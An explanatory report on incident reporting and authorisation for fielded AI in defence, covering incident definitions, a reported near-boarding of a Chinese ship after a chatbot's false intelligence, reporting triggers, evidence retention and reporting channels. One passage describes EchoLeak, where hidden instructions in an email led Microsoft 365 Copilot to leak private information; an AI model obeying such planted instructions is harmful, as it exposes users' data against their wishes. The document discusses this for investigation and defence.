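# Incident Reporting for Fielded AI in Military and Safety-Critical Systems, and How Past Failures Should Affect New Authorisations

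## Background: learned systems, operating records and authorisation

Incident reporting for fielded AI means recording what goes wrong with AI-enabled systems in real use, finding out why, and passing the findings to the people who run, repair and approve them. Aviation, medicine and conventional software engineering have reported incidents in this way for decades, and most of the well-documented cases come from those fields. AI makes several parts of the process harder, including deciding whether to authorise a system that has failed, or its successor, for use.

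This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A camera watches the approach road to a military base. Its software labels each passing vehicle as a car, van, lorry, bus, ambulance or armoured vehicle, and the label "armoured vehicle" sets off an alarm in the guardroom. A guard then looks out of the window and decides whether to lower the barrier. The base's approval covers only that road, from sunrise to sunset, in any weather, and allows up to 2 wrong labels per 1,000 vehicles.

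### Learned and programmed software

Engineers could build the labelling software by writing rules, such as one that counts any vehicle a laser measures at over 7 metres as a lorry or a bus. They could also collect a hundred thousand photographs, have people attach the right label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its "weights") until its output matches the labels often enough. With this second method, nobody writes down what an ambulance looks like. Here, a learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Such systems normally include written rules too. The camera's labels come from training, for example, while the rule that turns a label into an alarm is ordinary code. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for everyone in British defence who builds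 or uses AI, acknowledges that the learned and rule-based parts can blend until they look like one thing.

A learned system can be wrong without signalling a fault. The camera's model produces a label for every picture, including a picture of a horsebox or of mud on the lens. If it labels an ambulance in the rain as an armoured vehicle, the software has still run as built, with no crash or error code, and the log entry looks like any other. Many models also output a confidence score, but the score can be high for a wrong label. Programmed software can have silent errors too (someone may have chosen the 7 metres badly), but programmers can write a check for impossible inputs, such as a negative length. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that errors may be more subtle when the output is information rather than physical movement, and gives the example of credible but false text that misleads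 an operator. Incident reporting therefore depends on a person or a separate device noticing the error, so any count of known errors is a minimum.

Errors also depend heavily on operating conditions. Engineers call the places, inputs, tasks and users for which a system was approved its operational design domain. According to the same British directive, nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside it. The ministry acknowledges that traditional software can't be expected to be reliable outside its domain either. But an engineer can find the limits of a length rule by reading the rule, whereas the limits of a learned model depend on its training pictures, and the model may rely on features that a person would ignore. If most of the photographs of armoured vehicles showed wet, muddy ground, the model may be more likely to label any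 large vehicle as armoured when the ground is wet, which makes rain a hazard that no specification mentions.

Investigators can rarely trace such an error to one line of code. In conventional development, engineers link each requirement on the whole system to requirements on the software, then to detailed ones, then to the code and its tests, and investigators can follow these links backwards. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that with machine learning the links often break at the detailed requirements, and that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible. The Ministry relies instead on testing, which gives an estimate of overall risk but does not explain why a particular ambulance was mislabelled. The cause may be missing photographs, careless labels, or a replacement lens with slightly different colours. It may also be outside the model, in the alarm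 rule or the guardroom window.

The effects of a repair are also harder to trace in a learned model than in ordinary code. Suppose that engineers retrain the model with 2,000 extra photographs of ambulances in rain. Training adjusts weights that every label shares, so the model may label the ambulances correctly but start to label white delivery vans as ambulances. Conventional patches have side effects too, and software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not damaged behaviour that was acceptable before. With ordinary code, though, an engineer can also look up which functions use the altered line. For updated AI, the British directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour, and it lists "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of something the model had learned earlier, among the effects to look for. The camera's model stays fixed between updates, but some systems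 keep learning in use, and their behaviour can change without anyone deciding on a new version.

### The terms of an operating record

The table gives the terms in the sense they have throughout. Official definitions of an incident differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a system causes harm, leaves its approved limits or performs materially worse than approved | The guard lowers the barrier on a mislabelled ambulance, and a patient reaches hospital late |
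| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a later safeguard | The alarm sounds for an ambulance; the guard looks out and lets it pass |
| Exposure | The amount of use over which people count incidents: hours, miles, missions or decisions | 50,000 vehicles in six months |
| Corrective action | A change to the model, the surrounding system, the operating conditions or the procedures, made to stop a failure recurring | Retraining; a hood over the lens; no use in rain; a second guard's check |
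| Operating record | Exposure, incidents, near misses and corrective actions taken together | The six-month log, with the model version in use at each date |
| Risk owner | The person or body that accepts the remaining risk when a system is authorised | The base commander |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | An argument from test results, guard training and the view from the window |

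A single wrong label is not necessarily an incident, since the approval allows 2 in 1,000. An incident can also occur without harming anyone. If someone points the camera at a rail yard for a weekend, the system has operated outside its approved limits, even if every label was right.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, defines "failure" broadly. The term covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and the list of causes includes human error, jamming and enemy decoys as well as coding mistakes. Under this definition, a guard's misunderstanding of the alarm display belongs in the record as much as an incorrect label does.

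Error counts mean little without a measure of exposure, and an average rate can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose the guards compare the camera's labels with the gate log and find 195 errors among the 50,000 vehicles, or 3.9 per 1,000. In dry weather, 45,000 vehicles produced 45 errors (1 per 1,000). The other 5,000 vehicles came in rain and produced 150 errors (30 per 1,000). The camera's error rate is therefore well within the approved limit in dry weather but fifteen times the limit in rain. A second base where half the traffic arrives in rain should expect about 15.5 errors per 1,000, roughly four times the average in the first base's report, if the two rates hold on a different road.

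The record can be evidence for or against the safety case. The case for the camera might be that the model is seldom wrong and a guard checks every alarm before acting, so a wrong label seldom stops an ambulance. A near miss in which the guard caught the error supports the second step. But if the window fogs up in the rain, the model and the guard fail at the same time, and an argument that treated them as independent safeguards no longer holds. The UK Ministry of Defence also allows an argument that the AI adds no more risk than the technology or human judgement it replaces, so a record of how often guards misidentified vehicles before the camera was installed would be evidence too.

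Under the British directive, risk owners must judge throughout a system's life, not only at approval, whether the evidence is adequate for the reliance that people place on it. Before anyone reuses a model, including a retrained one, risk owners must also satisfy themselves that they have access to its known errors, weaknesses and assumptions.

### Who gives an authorisation

An authorisation is a formal decision that a system may enter service for stated purposes under stated conditions. Who makes the decision depends on the field, and sometimes on how dangerous the system appears to be.

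In British defence, a risk rating that combines likelihood and impact determines the level of approval required. Minor and moderate risks stay within the service or agency concerned. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and critical ones go to the ministry's second-ranking civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. An incident that exposes a weak control can therefore raise the rating and move the next decision to a more senior level.

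The British directive covers the camera, as its examples include object-recognition software for surveillance, but the American one excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If the camera's labels fed a weapon that selected and engaged targets without further human intervention, the weapon would usually need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Certain operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. "Fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, so calling a deployment a trial does not avoid the second review. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

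Civil arrangements vary more. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft's design and separately licenses the airline that flies it. Medical-device regulators authorise a product for a stated intended use, so software cleared to flag one disease on a scan is not cleared to flag another. In Europe a manufacturer needs approval for a vehicle type before selling it, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and the regulator intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A company often decides alone whether to release its own AI model, unless outside consent is required by law or a sector rule. It is then the developer, authorising body and risk owner, and holds most of the evidence about its own failures.

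### Four kinds of decision

When a system is first approved, it has no operating record of its own, so the decision-maker works from test results, a safety case and perhaps the history of similar systems.

When a changed version of a system comes up for approval, the available operating record is from the old version. For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense requires a new senior review when the algorithms differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. A newer US policy favours fewer reviews. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The department's announcement, as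 it appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the configuration must also be the same. These are the September terms; Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo is not specific to learned systems, for which it is hard to judge whether a change is "material". A modest retraining can alter any part of a system's behaviour, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its effects.

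A system can be put to a new use without any change to its software, such as when the camera is moved to a port or the alarm is allowed to lower the barrier by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the military example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but forces have used them with an operator making the final decision to engage. Years of good results under that arrangement would be evidence about the drone and operator together, but much weaker evidence about the drone alone.

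The decision to let a suspended system resume service follows a known failure. The UK Ministry of Defence requires that a system found to be behaving outside acceptable bounds leave service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. In practice, the decision to resume often overlaps with one of the other decisions. If the model is retrained to fix the wet-weather errors, permission to resume also approves a changed version. If the camera is switched off in rain instead, the old model returns under narrower conditions.

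An authorisation of any of these kinds can also be provisional. In his memo, Hegseth tells approving officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Operators then build up the operating record while the longer-term paperwork is still under way.

### The question for the next decision-maker

Current American policy makes it pressing to decide what the next decision-maker should be told about earlier failures, and how much those failures should count. The counter-drone memo directs officials to reuse clearances, test results and safety measures from other services and agencies, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. When one base reuses another's clearance, there is a fair case that it should also receive the record of the system's errors in rain. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous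 Warfare* reports on a letter of 19 October 2026 about Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. In it, Owen West and Max Strasiser promised that "evidence will decide outcomes", with competitions, exercises and combat performance determining which systems the department expands and which it cuts. That commits the department to using the record, but much depends on what the record includes. For example, a camera that detected every armoured vehicle in an exercise may also have raised false alarms for forty ambulances.

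## Deciding what counts as an incident or near miss

Someone has to decide which events belong in a system's operating record, and official definitions differ on this. Most start with harm, such as an injury or a repair bill. Harm is a poor test for a learned system, which can give a wrong answer without breaking, though it is a reasonable one for an engine or a gun turret, which usually fails by breaking or hitting something. In the spring of 2026, a wrong answer of this kind reportedly nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship, and some current definitions would have left it out of the record.

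### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up its answer in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence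 and found the mistake. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the intelligence on the manifest originated, responded to CNN. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the supposed destination, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The details are unconfirmed but specific enough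 to test a definition against.

### Five definitions

The newest definition is the "covered AI incident" in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The House passed the bill in July 2026 while the Senate was at an impasse, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The wording here comes from the May 2026 subcommittee draft.

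The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026) uses "safety occurrence" as an umbrella term, and the ministry's *Safety occurrence reporting and investigation* (2023) defines the separate terms under it. The US Department of Defense sorts mishaps into classes under its instruction 6055.07. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions of an "AI incident" and an "AI hazard" in 2024 so that governments could count the same things. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, uses the term "serious incident".

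| Term | Events with harm | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered AI incident (US House bill) | An AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm | Included if the system leaves its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails, materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm |
| Safety occurrence (UK defence) | Injury, ill health or death (an "accident"); loss of or damage to property, plant or equipment (an "incident") | Near misses, unsafe acts and unsafe conditions |
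| Mishap, Classes A to D (US defence) | Injury, occupational illness or property damage, ranked by severity and cost | Outside the classes |
| AI incident and AI hazard (OECD) | The development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights | An "AI hazard", if the event could plausibly lead to such harm |
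| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | An AI system's failure leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Not included |

The same word can mean different things in this table. In British defence, an "incident" is damage to things and an injury is an "accident", while the OECD counts both as incidents. Anyone adding up "incidents" from two organisations should first check what each one counted. British units also have little freedom to adapt the terms to AI. In its 2023 policy, the UK Ministry of Defence calls its definitions the only recognised ones for defence safety, and changing them requires explicit authority from the Director of Defence Safety. A unit that wants to log chatbot errors would probably need a separate list.

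### The ship under each definition

The episode with the Chinese ship does not fall into any of the American mishap classes, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. Fuel and crew time for aircraft that take off and land safely do not count as damage. Under the thresholds introduced for fiscal 2020, which change from time to time, an event was Class A if it caused at least $2.5 million of damage, a death or a permanent total disability. Class B began at $600,000, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and each could also be met by a set level of injury. The classes are good for comparing the severity of accidents across services and years, and the services collect hazard reports through other channels. But an approving official who asked only for a system's mishap history would not learn of this episode.

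The EU definition does not cover this case for two reasons. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a serious incident requires harm that has already occurred. A civilian customs service that made the same mistake but called off its boarding in time would have had no serious incident to report, even if its chatbot were classed as high-risk and therefore subject to the reporting duty. If officers had boarded and wrongly detained the crew, the clause on fundamental rights might have applied without any physical injury.

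The ship case is a hazard under the OECD's terms, because a boarding could plausibly have led to deaths. Another advantage of the OECD's wording is that it covers the *use* of an AI system as well as its malfunction, so the event qualifies before anyone settles whether the fault lay with the chatbot or with the analyst who trusted it. However, the terms do not require anyone to report such events.

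British policy would probably have covered the event if it had happened to British forces, though a safety officer could argue otherwise. A near miss is an event that could have caused injury, ill health, death or damage but caused none, and an armed boarding clearly has that potential. However, the policy concerns people to whom the ministry owes a duty of care. That includes a British boarding party, but whether it includes Chinese sailors is much less clear. The analyst's conduct might also count as an "unsafe act", which departs from a generally recognised safe way of doing a task and so makes an accident more likely. That would require a recognised way to check a chatbot's answer, and there seems to have been none in the American case. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* cites intelligence experts who told CNN that the US has no single set of standards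 for verifying what these tools produce.

The House draft fits best because it covers harm that could foreseeably have resulted. A boarding is a foreseeable consequence of telling a military at war that a ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether the draft's other clauses apply. The needless launch of aircraft may or may not count as "operational harm". Whether the chatbot left its approved guardrails depends on what guardrails the command had set, and possibly on whether it had approved the chatbot at all. Without the foreseeable-harm clause, a commander could have decided in good faith that there was nothing to report.

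The clause's breadth creates difficulties. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the draft's definitions "incredibly broad" and points out that the draft does not define "harms" or make clear who must report. In the ship case, the analyst, the commanders who received the report and the chatbot's supplier could each have assumed that reporting the incident was someone else's job. Another text before the U.S. Congress applies its own definition of "covered incident" to contractors that supply frontier models to the department, so the answer might also depend on who built the chatbot.

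### What a label would have changed

Paragraph 40 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, requires anyone in British defence who uses AI to develop a product such as a document or an image to state clearly that they have done so. For high-risk products, the directive recommends, but does not require, that the risk owner have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. The directive excludes common office tools when the resulting material carries little risk. An intelligence report that could lead to the boarding of a foreign ship would almost certainly not qualify for that exception.

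Officials found the error once they examined the underlying intelligence, and a label would probably have led them to do so sooner. Schuler relates that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A line at the top stating that AI had identified the cargo would have given officials a reason to check before aircraft took off.

I would not expect too much of a label on its own, though. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Readers will also pay less attention to a label that appears on most documents. And the analyst used AI for two different jobs, but a label saying only that AI had helped would be equally true of a report that a person researched and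 a chatbot only formatted. A more useful label would state which conclusions came from the AI and whether anyone had compared them with the manifest.

Another provision in the UK Ministry of Defence directive might have helped more. It recommends identifying alternative sources of information, and their provenance, where AI gives "advice" to an operator. An analyst required to do this would have had to find a second source for the cargo.

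The label also matters for the operating record. If nobody knows that AI contributed to a false report, the error will be recorded as an analyst's mistake, and whoever next considers approving the chatbot won't know about it.

### Triggers beyond harm

Learned systems can show signs of trouble before anyone is in danger, and a rule can list those signs as sufficient grounds for a report.

Use outside the operating conditions is the easiest of these to define. It should count even if the output was right, because a correct answer outside the conditions may be luck. The camera in the earlier example is approved only from sunrise to sunset, so its software could compare the clock with a sunrise table and log every label it produces at night. This trigger is useless if nobody has written the conditions down. That is a particular problem with chatbots, because they accept questions about anything.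 Unless a command has set limits, for example that analysts may use a chatbot to summarise a manifest but not to identify cargo, no question counts as outside the conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends setting out the operating conditions, including the context of use, for AI in information systems too.

Operator overrides are another early sign. An override happens when a person rejects or reverses the system's output, as when the guard lets a mislabelled ambulance through. Overrides are easy to log, but they need interpreting because operators are sometimes wrong to override. A fall in overrides can mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking its output, which the Wharton findings make a real possibility. Someone should therefore also review a sample of the cases in which the operator agreed with the system.

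The Chinese ship case best fits the trigger "a confident error caught late". An output can be confident without a numerical score, because a flat statement in a standard format has the same effect on the reader. The report should record that someone accepted a wrong output and acted on it or passed it on before anyone noticed, and how far the error travelled. An analyst who spots a false cargo description on the screen and deletes it is using a chatbot normally, and this does not meet the trigger. In the reported case, the description passed from the analyst to commanders and then to aircrews, and the potential consequences of the error grew at each step.

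Performance drift may involve no event to report. A lens gets dirty or a new model of van appears on the road, and the error rate rises gradually over several months. The House bill defines a covered AI incident as "an event", which fits drift badly. Its term "covered AI vulnerability" fits better because it includes systemic issues that could materially affect mission performance. Detecting drift requires a baseline, regular sampling and a threshold, set in advance, at which someone must file a report.

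Suppose that each month the guards compare 1,000 randomly chosen labels with the gate log. If the camera's true error rate is 2 per 1,000, its approved limit, they will find 2 errors in an average month. Chance will produce some worse months. If the errors are independent of each other, the probabilities follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

| Number of errors that triggers a report | Chance of a report in a month when the true rate is still 2 per 1,000 | Chance of a report in a month when the true rate has risen to 6 per 1,000 |
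|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |

With a trigger of 4, the guards will report a healthy camera about once every seven months, but they will usually catch a tripled error rate in the first month. With a trigger of 6, they will raise a false alarm about once in five years, but they will miss a tripled error rate in its first month almost half the time. No trigger removes both kinds of mistake. A larger sample reduces both but requires more checking.

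### Low and high thresholds

Definitions written in words involve the same trade-off, though nobody can calculate it as precisely. The argument against a low threshold is mainly that it would produce too many reports. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and produced tens of millions of prompts within five months. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 million prompts and that one answer in a thousand was wrong about something that could foreseeably cause significant harm. If users noticed and reported every such error, the department would receive 20,000 reports in five months, or more than 130 a day. Reviewers would start to skim them, users who never heard back would stop filing, and the serious reports would be hard to find among the rest.

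A low threshold may also make contractors less open. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that they may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness is reportable. This is a prediction by a law firm that advises contractors, not a finding, but the incentive is plausible.

The case against a high threshold is that it loses warnings. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, adds that several sources said young analysts in particular were likely to trust these tools without enough questioning, and that some older officials blamed AI for pressure to produce intelligence faster. If the sources are right, the ship error was one of a series. A rule that waits for injury or damage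 would have recorded none of these errors, and the first incident it recorded might have been a gunfight on the ship's deck.

Losing warnings seems to me a worse problem than receiving too many reports, because volume is easier to manage. British defence already separates two duties that other schemes combine. "Reporting" is the routine recording of every occurrence, while "notification" is an urgent message, usually by telephone, about the serious ones. The UK Ministry of Defence requires notification of deaths, specified injuries and any occurrence likely to attract public or media interest, so a case can be urgent even if nobody is hurt. The threshold for recording an occurrence can then be low, provided the entry takes a minute and the threshold for interrupting a senior officer stays high.

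### A decision rule

The following rule applies that division to learned systems. The person who notices the event can use it without knowing the cause.

1. **Record an incident** if the system contributed to injury, damage or a failed mission, if anyone used it outside its operating conditions, or if a regular sample reached the number of errors set in advance.
2. **Record a near miss** if the system produced a wrong output and someone acted on it or passed it on as fact. Also record one if injury, damage or a wrongful use of force would have followed had the safeguard that caught the error failed.
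3. **Add any other error to a running count**, kept alongside the exposure, without a separate report.
4. **Notify someone senior the same day** if the harm was serious or could have been, or if other people are using the same model for the same task.

The hardest judgement is what "would have followed", since a pessimist can connect almost any error to a disaster. To limit the guesswork, the rule has the person filing the report imagine that the one safeguard that worked was missing and everything else was unchanged. Whoever later weighs the record, not the person filing the report, judges how likely that safeguard was to fail. Without the officials' late look at the intelligence, the boarding of the Chinese ship would apparently have gone ahead, so it is a near miss that calls for same-day notification. The ambulance that the guard waves through is also a near miss, but needs only a local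 report. A car labelled as a van is simply added to the count.

The method fails if two safeguards share a weakness. A draft report with a false cargo description might still have to pass two reviewers, and removing one would leave the other. But if both reviewers would consult the same chatbot, they should count as one safeguard, and the false description should be recorded as a near miss.

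## Preserving the evidence and filing the report

Evidence about a failure in a learned system can disappear within hours. Suppose the camera at the base mislabels an ambulance at noon. By evening the guard has restarted the display, the camera has recorded over the pictures from noon and the supplier has installed an update, so nobody can run the model that made the error. Before writing the report, whoever notices an incident or near miss should copy the pictures and logs to storage that the camera can't overwrite, note the model version and delay any update.

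Article 73 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule can conflict with the need for a quick repair, but engineers can usually save a complete working copy of the old software before they install the new version.

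### What the record should contain

The record of a vehicle camera failure needs the exact version of the model, the alarm rule, the threshold at which the alarm sounds and any hardware that affects the picture, such as a replacement lens. Writing only "the vehicle camera" doesn't identify what failed. For a chatbot, the record also needs the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend putting the exact version in every report so that investigators can group incidents from the same system and try to reproduce them. CNN could not identify the chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship. An official deciding whether to approve a chatbot would learn little from a record with the same gap.

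The raw input matters because a description of it already reflects someone's theory of what went wrong. The description "ambulance, in rain" suggests that rain caused the error, while the original picture might show a smear on the lens. For a chatbot, the input includes the user's question and every document or search result that the software added to it.

A saved transcript also spares investigators from having to recreate an answer later, which may fail because many chatbots answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose a chatbot produces a false cargo description in one run out of twenty. An investigator who repeats the question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the error (0.95^10), and would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

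The record should include the system's outputs, their confidence scores and the second-ranked labels. A higher alarm threshold might have helped if the model gave "armoured vehicle" a score of 0.48 and "ambulance" 0.46, but probably not if the scores were 0.91 and 0.06. Some language models also produce a reasoning trace, a written chain of steps before the answer. It can show where a false assumption entered, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such traces do not always match the process that produced the answer. Investigators should treat the trace as a lead to check against other evidence.

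The record of operating conditions includes the weather, light, place, task and user, and whether the approval covered them. Whether the approval covered them is easiest to establish on the day, because a year later the approval may have changed and someone would have to work out which conditions applied at the time.

What the operator saw may differ from what the model produced. The display might label a score of 0.51 as "high confidence", or show the alarm but hide the picture, so the record should include a screenshot. It should also give the time the operator had, the action taken and whether the operator checked the output against anything else. It helps to take this account before the operator reads the logs, because people readily adjust their memories to fit what they learn afterwards.

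The entry on safeguards should cover those that missed the error as well as the one that caught it. If a guard stopped an error that two automatic checks had missed, the system came closer to harm than "caught by safeguard" suggests.

Exposure since the last report is the field people most easily forget, because nothing about the incident prompts them to count the uneventful days. The report should break exposure down by the conditions that matter. The camera made 77% of its errors in rain, for instance, but only 10% of the vehicles in the gate log arrived in rain. Without the second figure, the first wouldn't be evidence that rain was a problem. For the same reason, the base should keep a random sample of ordinary pictures as well as the failures. Otherwise, investigators can see what the failures have in common but can't tell whether the successes share it.

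A completed record for the near miss with the ambulance might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Labelling model 3.2, installed 4 March; alarm rule 1.1, threshold 0.60; original lens |
| Input | Original picture, with the four pictures before and after it |
| Output | "Armoured vehicle", 0.91; second label "ambulance", 0.06 |
| Operating conditions | 14:20, daylight, heavy rain; covered by the approval |
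| Operator | Heard the alarm, looked out after 5 seconds, recognised the ambulance and left the barrier up |
| Safeguards | Guard's view from the window worked; no automatic check exists |
| Exposure since last report | 2,100 vehicles in dry weather, 240 in rain |

The software can fill in the first three rows and the traffic count automatically, so the guard has only a few minutes' work. At 2 megabytes each, pictures of all 50,000 vehicles from six months take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A drone that records continuous video from several sensors produces far more data, so its operators may have to keep all of it for a short period and save the relevant part when someone files a report.

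### What investigators need from the developer

The base can save its own pictures, but much of the evidence may be on the supplier's computers. Ezell and colleagues worked out what evidence investigators would need for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves using tools such as a web browser or an email account. They sort it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools.

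An activity log covers more than the conversation a user sees. An agent usually consists of one or more models and ordinary code that passes text between them, filters it and sends commands to tools. The researchers recommend recording each component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps. Without these records, an investigator may know that an agent ignored an error message but not whether the message reached the model. For each tool, the researchers also want a record of its state before, during and after the agent's use, such as the contents of a shopping basket, and of how the agent gained access. Developers should also keep a change log for every version, covering new training data, training methods and surrounding code.

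Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on a language model. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot give away private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. Outsiders can't tell from the public advisories how Copilot's filters were designed. They also can't tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. To judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause, investigators would need the logs, any reasoning traces and the change log for the fix.

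Much of this material is sensitive, so under the proposal the report contains only a redacted log, the version and links to public documentation. The developer archives the complete logs and internal documents and shows them to investigators on request, if necessary on its own premises. In severe cases, investigators might also get access to the model's internals.

The archive's retention period is a weak point. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. The researchers recommend that developers set a default retention period, extend it if an investigation begins, and keep data longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent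 handles money.

A military customer has good reason to want the supplier to store nothing, since the questions it asks the model may reveal operations. The customer then has to keep the full logs itself, or nobody will have them. The contract is the natural place to settle who keeps the logs. It is also the place to set out the supplier's duty to preserve old versions of the model, because the customer can't save a model that runs on someone else's servers.

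The framework is a proposal, and its only worked example uses public information. No one has yet shown that investigators with all this evidence would identify the right cause more often. The argument for keeping the evidence is that investigators can ignore irrelevant logs but can't recover logs the developer has deleted.

### Where the report goes

The reporting channels differ in who must file, how quickly, to whom and what outsiders eventually see. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order, amended in 2025, that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires reports from "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest AI models.

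| Channel | Who must report | How fast | To whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence | Personnel, through their unit | Urgent notification of serious occurrences; routine recording of the rest | The unit's safety staff, and the Defence Accident Investigation Branch in serious cases | Reports of formal service inquiries, with redactions |
| US military mishap system | The unit or command | Depends on the service and the severity class | The service's safety centre | Statistics and some legal investigation reports |
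| House bill's AI programme (not law) | Not clearly specified | "Prompt", with no number of days | A designated Pentagon official | No public release required; Congress receives an annual report |
| NHTSA order, as amended in 2025 | Vehicle manufacturers and operators named in the order | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for many lesser crashes of automated vehicles | NHTSA | Crash data, with some fields withheld |
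| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | No automatic publication |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summaries |

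NHTSA's order has the most practical trigger of the group. A company must consider whether a crash is reportable if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so nobody first has to decide whether the software was at fault. This suits vehicles that mix learned perception with programmed rules, because finding the cause of a crash may take months. The published data are less satisfactory because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the software version, the narrative and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions confidential. Someone approving a similar system would probably want those fields most. Companies can also leave essential facts out of a report, as Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did after a crash in 2023.

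The European and Californian deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the incident, so they don't address slow discovery. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer spots an error after six weeks, the evidence is gone before the reporting period begins. The European duty will not apply in practice until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Despite the Act's military exclusion, a defence buyer of a civilian product can still ask its supplier for any reports from civilian use.

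British defence relies on people in the unit to start the reporting process. This suits visible events, such as a collision or an injury. An AI error in a document is harder to report this way, because the person who used the document may work in a different headquarters from the person who used the AI. In that case, neither unit's safety staff would know everything that happened.

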